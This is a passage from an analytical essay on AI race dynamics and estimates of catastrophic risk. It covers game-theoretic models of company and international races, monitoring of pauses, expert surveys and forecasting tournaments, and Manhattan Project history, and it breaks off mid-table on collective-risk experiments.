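Fixing either problem alone removes most of the risk, because each makes the other worse, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. Gan attributes 65 percent to it, averaging over the two orders in which the problems can be removed. That average falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

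The prize's influence is also partly assumed, because Gan chose its strength so that three companies would use 50 percent of their computing power for research, as they do in the scenario. The model shows how strong the competition must be for companies to devote that much to research, but it is not independent evidence that they care so much about winning.

If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as that from a rule that binds everyone. UChicago Harris gives a more optimistic account of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, in which a credible commitment to caution should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. With two companies, the rival always slows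 down, but with three, the rivals do so only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company has at stake apart from the prize.

Companies also respond to safer technology by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and nobody changed pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Their response cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. In the earlier example, the laggard's response more than cancelled the gain because it switched from not deploying to deploying, whereas Gan's companies were already racing and sped up a little.

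Gan finds that complete openness about research would work as well as a common rule. If every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each company's research would make everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own. The companies would then slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The common rule could also let a foreign rival overtake, because it delays the end of takeoff by 51 months, while a halted leader could stay ahead of its foreign rival for only one year. The best common rule that delays development by no more than a year still leaves a 47 percent risk.

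### Why an agreement between countries may expire

A longer delay would need the foreign rival's cooperation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause in which a leading country and one six months behind both continue safety research. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, both would race.

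If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A country then prefers to comply if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. With m discoveries expected per month and w months in which to respond, this requires

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ 0.32.

When the pause begins, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, so the response time w is 12 months and m must be at least 0.032 discoveries a month. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. They will therefore accept an m of at most 0.056, which is enough only if w is at least 6.9 months.

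The response time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheated after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that cheated after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. In the example, the agreement stops being enforceable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, and an enforceable promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start.

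Agreement is also harder when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would require more monitoring than either country would pay for. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. By these figures, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards to last.

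At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Rational governments comply because the gamble isn't worth it, but a government that overestimates its chances may cheat. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so enforceable terms don't guarantee that the countries will trust each other enough to keep them.

Gan's dates depend on payoffs he made up and on what counts as a decisive advantage. He assumes that the leader suffers a serious loss if the follower overtakes it during the pause. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

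### Why the models give conflicting advice

In all these models, a catastrophe harms every player, but the models differ on whether one player's restraint reduces the danger and whether rivals can see that restraint and respond to it.

| Model | Does one player's restraint reduce the danger? | Can rivals respond? | What can support restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if it still wins | No, each team chooses once | Less enmity or fewer teams |
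| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, by its share of the race | Yes, to a commitment made in advance | Credible commitments, fewer firms or a cautious public project |
| Tan | No, the rival deploys with the same risk | No, the first deployment ends the race | Liability or a shared prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if the leader slows down | Yes, but hidden progress delays the response | The threat of a race |
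| Gan, on companies | Yes, by its share of the hazard | Partly, by choosing a new constant pace | A binding common rule or complete openness |
| Gan, on countries | Yes, but the rival may overtake | Yes, if monitoring reveals cheating in time | Affordable monitoring and the threat to restart |

These assumptions explain why greater danger restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not the countries in Tan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI, so the leading firm can make everyone safer by pausing. In Tan's model, a country that pauses just lets its rival create the same danger. Evidence that AI is dangerous should therefore slow a leader more when its rival is well behind than when its rival is about to launch.

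Advice about transparency conflicts for a similar reason. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so they use information about capabilities mainly to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can start racing when it sees the other cheat, so the same information discourages cheating. Tan expects verification to calm a race while both countries are far from AGI, but to provoke a sprint if one discovers that the other is close to building it. Governments using inspections to support a pause would therefore do better to start them early, and to agree beforehand on how they will respond to a breach and how the loser will share in the benefits.

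## Surveys and forecasts: where the probabilities come from

All of these models take a probability of catastrophe as an input. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes the way insurers count car accidents, so analysts ask experts or practised forecasters for their judgment, break the event into steps that are easier to judge, or look for past events that resemble it. Their estimates range from well under 1 percent to over 90 percent.

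### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a response rate of 15 percent.

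Many of the researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
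| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

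Another question is closer to what the launch models need, because researchers answering it were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was again 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, lower than the 16.2 percent in the table. The respondents behind the 16.2 percent figure gave a higher mean even though they could allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds such machines.

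AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. A small shift in answers can double the median because people favour round numbers. In 2023, 47 percent of researchers had already answered at least 10 percent, so an increase of three percentage points was enough to bring the median to 10 percent.

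Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way. Researchers do seem to raise the subject less often unprompted. Portfolio cites a separate study that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

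The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent on a similar question. The 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and so received fewer invitations.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others missed, or people who were already worried may have read more about the risk.

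### Forecasters who compared several dangers

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 169 people about AI, nuclear weapons and disease. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

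Large disagreements remained after the discussion. Grace and colleagues cite median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0.38 percent among superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk generally.

How the dangers compare depends on what counts as a disaster. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100 were 4 percent for nuclear weapons, 2.13 percent for AI and 1.8 percent for disease. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, they gave disease only about 0.01 percent and considered AI nearly forty times as likely a cause. Someone who wants to prevent all such catastrophes therefore has more reason to speed up AI that could protect against other dangers than someone concerned only with extinction.

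Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, 10 percent for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, balance the two risks differently from the superforecasters' forecasts. His pandemic estimate is more than 300 times their extinction figure for disease. Ord also counts disasters that people survive but never recover from, which probably explains only part of the gap. If AI made the world pandemic-proof, that would be a substantial benefit on Ord's figures but would barely affect humanity's chance of survival on the superforecasters' figures.

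Past accuracy doesn't yet show whether to believe superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute hopes that questions due by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

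The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If superforecasters on that panel still think extinction is unlikely, it isn't because they expect slower AI progress than experts do.

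Samotsvety (2022), a group of successful forecasters, gave much higher numbers than the tournament's superforecasters. Eleven members estimated the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. Their combined estimate was 25 percent, with individual answers from 3 to 91.5 percent. Five of them had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, before joining the group, and the combined estimate of those five was 14 percent. With so few people, the difference may be chance, but it fits a commenter's point in the forum post *Is it so much to ask* that people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts about it.

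### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear reactors, since meltdowns are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them. They use fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back to the failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that an AND gate means several failures must all happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Event trees work forward from an initial failure to its possible consequences.

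*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses fault trees to map the conditions under which an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself could lead to a catastrophe, and the points where people could intervene. The model provides a structure for calculating the risk, but its users have to supply the probabilities.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence and a 40 percent chance that its goals conflict with ours. There are also two safeguards, each with a 50 percent chance of failing. If a catastrophe requires both safeguards to fail independently, its probability is

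0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8 percent.

The probability is 16 percent if the safeguards share a weakness and always fail together, and 24 percent if the failure of either one is enough. An analyst can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of three from the same four judgments, depending on how they draw the tree.

Shared causes create a second problem when analysts are unsure of the inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 90 percent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. The risk of catastrophe is then 72.9 percent in the hard case and 0.1 percent in the easy one. For an analyst who thinks both cases equally likely, the overall risk is the average of those two figures, 36.5 percent. Using the average chance of 50 percent for each failure would give only 12.5 percent.

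In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates studies this kind of uncertainty about inputs. He concludes that researchers should spend less effort predicting when AI will arrive and more on questions such as whether alignment will be easy, which he considers the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. He cautions that his results hold only under specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

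### Looking for past events that resemble AI

Base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, work well for natural dangers because humanity has survived them for so long, but superhuman AI has no such record. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible comparisons and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried this before.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something that has never happened in n trials will happen in the next one as 1/(n + 2). If we compare superintelligence with ten earlier technologies that changed the world without destroying it, the estimated chance that it destroys the world is 8.3 percent, but if we use a hundred technologies, the estimate falls to about 1 percent. The rule also treats AI as a typical member of the group, but people who are worried about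 AI think it differs from earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

### Combining estimates that disagree

If one expert puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, the average is 20.5 percent. Many forecasters instead combine the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds here are 1/99 and 2/3, so the combined odds are about 0.082, or a probability of 7.6 percent.

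This difference is large enough to reverse the decision. In the launch model, with a background hazard of 1 percent a year and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once AI risk is below 9.1 percent. It should therefore launch immediately if the risk is 7.6 percent, but wait about eight years if it is 20.5 percent.

If one of the two experts is right and we have no idea which, the average is correct. In 200 such situations, 100 would carry a 1 percent risk and 100 a 40 percent risk, so we should expect 41 catastrophes, a rate of 20.5 percent. Combining the odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating roughly from the same evidence and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor.

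Each method is sensitive to different people's answers. If the optimist lowers her estimate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the average hardly moves, but the combined odds fall to the equivalent of a 0.8 percent probability. A single answer of zero makes the combined odds zero, whatever the others answer. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski, who reworked the AI Impacts data and released his code so that others can try different methods.

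No pooling method can make up for judgments that all have the same origin. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question. The researchers warn that the answers are not independent, because the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. Human experts can share errors too, like the developers in the unilateralist's curse.

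### How the risk changes with speed

Even a perfect estimate of the total risk wouldn't show whether to go faster or slower. Suppose the risk of launching today equals the tournament's median forecast for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, which is 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for the experts. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons and disease together correspond to a background hazard of about 0.08 percent a year. If we treat all these disasters as equally bad and final, the launch model gives the following results.

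| AI risk today | If research cuts it by 10% a year | If research cuts it by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13% | Wait about 10 years | Launch now |
| 12% | Wait about 27 years | Wait about 50 years |

For someone who accepts the lower estimate, the whole decision depends on how fast research reduces the risk, which the tournament didn't ask about.

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

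| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

Opinion barely changed between the two surveys, although support for "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent. In 2023, researchers were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Their answers therefore reflect what they would want for humanity as a whole, and don't show whether a company should slow down while its rivals continue. The answers also combine all of people's hopes and fears about AI, so someone who chose "faster" may expect more danger but think the benefits are worth it.

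A smaller poll suggests more support for slowing down. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 percent wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, says more than half favoured slowing or stopping. These results don't necessarily show that opinion has changed, because the poll concerned only the most advanced systems and came nearly two years after the AI Impacts survey.

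Some estimates depend on what people do. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but only five if cost-effective precautions were taken. Those precautions aren't the same as a slower pace, and the study's definition of catastrophe includes losses of more than $100 billion, which are far less severe than extinction.

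*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a report that Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To calculate the value of a slowdown, we would also need his estimate of the risk with a slowdown. The AI Futures Project gives both figures for such a comparison, 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent with its risk cap, but only as an illustration.

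The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has estimated how likely different speeds of AI progress are, but not how risky each would be. *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance to slow progress, though one reader argues that this misreports the answers.

No published survey or tournament appears to have asked the same people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe both with and without a deliberate slowdown in AI development. A survey that did so would need to include the reason for the slowdown, because a deliberate delay may not have the same effect as the naturally late arrival in Forethought's estimates.

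### Whether such weak numbers can guide a decision

Some scientists think these probabilities shouldn't guide policy. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A single forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction can't be falsified, because nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened, and survival is the more likely outcome even if the forecast is right. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade reasonable, admits that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

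The best evidence for this objection is an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite in their preprint. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Their answers were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' quantitative training may reduce this effect, but acknowledge that substantial framing effects count against the accuracy of those respondents' forecasts too.

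A developer that refuses to use probabilities still has to choose a speed, though, and if it launches, it is acting as if the risk were low enough. Analysts have two ways to investigate how precise the probabilities need to be for that decision.

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see which of them change the answer. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait as long as AI risk is above 1 percent. Two people who put AI risk at 2 and 40 percent would both wait today, though they would disagree about how long. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 9.1 percent, so the first person would launch today and the second would wait.

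In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates a related question, whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more computing power or more human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate at which AI research becomes more efficient accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined, so he recommends collecting better data on it.

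But an input can be very uncertain without affecting what anyone should do. The value of information measures this as the gain in expected value from learning the input before choosing. In the ten-year example, AI risk is 10 percent now and 6 percent after a ten-year wait, and the background hazard is 0.3 percent a year, so waiting gives a 91.2 percent chance of survival and building now gives 90 percent. In the table, one input at a time is uncertain, with two equally likely values that average to the original.

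| Uncertain input | Possible values | Build now if it is | Gain from learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk today (falls by 40% over the ten years) | 5% or 15% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| AI risk after ten years | 2% or 10% | 10% | 1.3 points |
| Background hazard per year | 0.1% or 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |

For example, if AI risk after ten years will be 2 percent, waiting gives a 95.1 percent chance of survival. If it will still be 10 percent, building now gives a 90 percent chance. Someone who knew which was true would survive 92.6 percent of the time on average, 1.3 percentage points more than someone who always waited.

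In this example, learning how much ten years of research would achieve is worth about three times as much as learning today's risk, which is closer to the subject of most survey questions. All three gains are large compared with the likely cost of research. Even a gain of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of survival is worth about $30,000 per person at the value of a statistical life that US agencies use. A real study would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less than the figures in the table.

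Critics can reply that the calculation still assigns even odds to values nobody has measured. Different odds would change the gains and might change the ranking. An analyst who distrusts any such odds can use the worst-case or regret rules that Gan applied to pauses. The narrower conclusion that more research is worthwhile is easier to defend. The original inputs already favour waiting, so researchers could spend the first year studying how quickly the risk falls. If they found that humanity should have launched at once, the year's delay would have lowered its chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points.

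## Historical cases and experimental games: how people act when a rival seems close

In most of the race models, rivals know roughly how dangerous the technology is and how far ahead they are, but real governments have had to guess both while the work was under way. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented example. Its scientists accepted one danger to avoid another, and historians can now compare what the scientists believed with what was true.

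### The race against Germany

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Britain, argued in a memorandum that a bomb was feasible and that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one, so Britain should start production quickly even if it never intended to attack with it. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

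American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In a June memo, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that its scientists were as capable as his own colleagues and had started earlier. He also wanted the American programme to speed up, so the warning helped his case, though his fear seems to have been sincere.

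Germany was a serious competitor at that point. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial capacity for a bomb project. In April 1942, its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But Germany had driven out many of its best scientists, and during 1942 its leaders decided that a bomb would take too much effort, just as the United States was moving from research to production. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three.

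Ignorance about Germany also led the Americans towards a second weapon, radioactive poison. After they got a reactor working in late 1942, they feared that Germany had done so years earlier and was storing radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943, some of the leading scientists were working out which isotopes would work best. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack. Ord offers the episode as a counterexample to the theory that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous.

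### Whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a small group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, a single test could start a fire that would spread around the world and kill everyone.

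Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the idea seriously enough to travel across the country to consult Compton, an expert on how very hot air cools. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists therefore relied on theory when they tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

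Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report the following year. They compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while electrons in the air radiate energy away, and because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes. The reaction dies out if

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

is above 1. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei had as large a chance of fusing as their size allowed. The safety factor still stayed above 1, but it fell as the temperature rose. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their lowest value, about 1.6, at a temperature equivalent to more than 100 billion degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

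The three physicists concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but they asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplied the data in the 1950s, years after the first test, using an accelerator the government had built for the purpose. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so Bethe had been right.

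### The "three in a million" figure

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. In the version usually quoted, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist Horgan, gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

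Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. He had been a little more cautious after the war, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. The 1946 report contains a ratio of energies and no probability, so it supports neither version of Buck's number.

Suppose the estimate of three in a million had been correct. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss from the test would have been about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people on an average day. If we count only people then alive, shortening such a war by a few hours would have made the test worthwhile. On the impersonal view, if the future would last a billion equally valuable years, the same risk is as bad as a 3,000-year delay.

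The more serious problem is that the calculation itself might have been wrong. Ord compares it with the one Los Alamos scientists made for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when they predicted an explosion of 5 megatons. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other form, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and by then they knew more physics. Ord therefore doubts that the wartime scientists could have put their chance of a major error below 1 percent.

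If the chance of a major error was 1 percent, and the chance of ignition given such an error was also 1 percent, the total risk was 1 in 10,000. That is more than 30 times the three in a million attributed to Compton. For the total risk to fall below his figure, the chance of ignition given an error would have to be under 0.03 percent. The second 1 percent is only an illustration, but with any very small risk estimate, most of the remaining danger may lie in the possibility that the analysts have made a mistake.

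Ord recommends having one team look for the strongest arguments against going ahead and another repeat the analysis independently. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe, since their country badly wanted it. They also did not ask the rest of the world, which would have shared the consequences.

One good argument for continuing despite the risk was that stopping the American project would not have removed the danger. If Teller had been right, a German test could have ignited the atmosphere just as easily. As in Tan's model, this argument works only if the rival would build anyway, and Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

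### What the Americans learned, and why they continued

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not persuaded. He wrote to a British field marshal in January 1944 that he couldn't dismiss the threat while this conclusion was still open to doubt, because the evidence for it was indirect. The British had not seen a bomb programme, but one could still have existed.

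Finding nothing is still evidence, however. Suppose the chance of a German bomb programme had seemed to be 50 percent, and British agents would have noticed a real one 80 percent of the time. When they found nothing, the chance should have fallen to about 17 percent, or to about 5 percent if they would have noticed a real one 95 percent of the time. Someone calculating expected value would have used the lower number immediately, but Groves carried on as if nothing had changed until he was nearly certain there was no German programme.

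Others changed their minds sooner. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in one.

The best evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to search German laboratories. In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the mission captured documents at Strasbourg. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, who considered them irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. American scientists had earlier warned the president that Germany might be two years ahead.

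The danger from Germany had justified starting the atomic bomb project, but almost everyone kept working on it after that danger disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left, and later said that his whole purpose in being there had ended. By then the project had another goal, to use the bomb against Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that this would change the emphasis of the programme. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a deterrent, but it was now intended for attacking a country that had no atomic bomb.

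Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing was a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, even though signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Both positions make sense, because Einstein was judging the decision by its outcome and Ord by what people knew in 1939 and 1940. The case for racing was strong then but had mostly disappeared by the end of 1944.

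More openness would not necessarily have slowed the race to build an atomic bomb. Some scientists might have stopped if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given its bomb project a low priority. But Ord thinks that better information before 1942 would probably have made the Americans go faster, and that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known about the American one.

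### The missile gap

American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, they feared the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 100 of them by about 1960 and 500 within another year or two. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

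In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union then built a large force of its own.

The analysts based their early forecasts mainly on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but Soviet leaders had decided to build few of their clumsy first model and wait for a better one. Compton reasoned in much the same way in 1942, when he inferred what Germany was probably doing from what its scientists were able to do. Like the Soviet Union, Germany had the ability but had chosen not to use it.

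### When the rival really was close

Two famous mistakes don't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. People remember these cases because the fears proved wrong, and opponents of racing have a reason to cite them. To find out how often such fears are mistaken, a historian would have to list every time a government thought a rival was close, regardless of how it turned out.

By contrast, the United States underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb. Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence, writes that officials and scientists agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, almost four years sooner. The error confused American leaders all the more because their intelligence services had been right about Germany.

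The Soviet Union caught up partly because the United States had raced. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Niels Bohr had proposed bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets. A developer that expects its work to leak should therefore count speeding up its rivals as a drawback of racing.

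A high rate of false alarms can also be consistent with good decisions. Let F be the loss from racing against a rival that isn't there and M the loss from ignoring one that is. Racing is better if the chance of a real rival is above

F ÷ (F + M).

If ignoring a real rival is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a government should race whenever the chance that the rival is real is above 10 percent. Racing can then be the right decision even if the rival turns out not to exist in almost nine cases out of ten. The scientists of 1940 could reasonably have seen their choice this way, since a false alarm seemed to cost mainly money. If the race itself might cause a catastrophe, the harm from a false alarm (F) is much larger. When F equals the harm from ignoring a real rival (M), the government should race only if the rival is more likely than not to be real.

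### Experiments with a shared loss

Experimenters can change one condition at a time and see how people respond, whereas historians can't rerun the 1940s with better intelligence. Economists and biologists have run such experiments using games in which a group loses money unless its members sacrifice enough. They designed the best-known ones with climate change in mind.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, which required an average of €20 from each player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability the experimenters had announced in advance. Ten groups played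 at each level of risk. The two middle columns of the table are expected values.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each player's expected money if all give €20 | If nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
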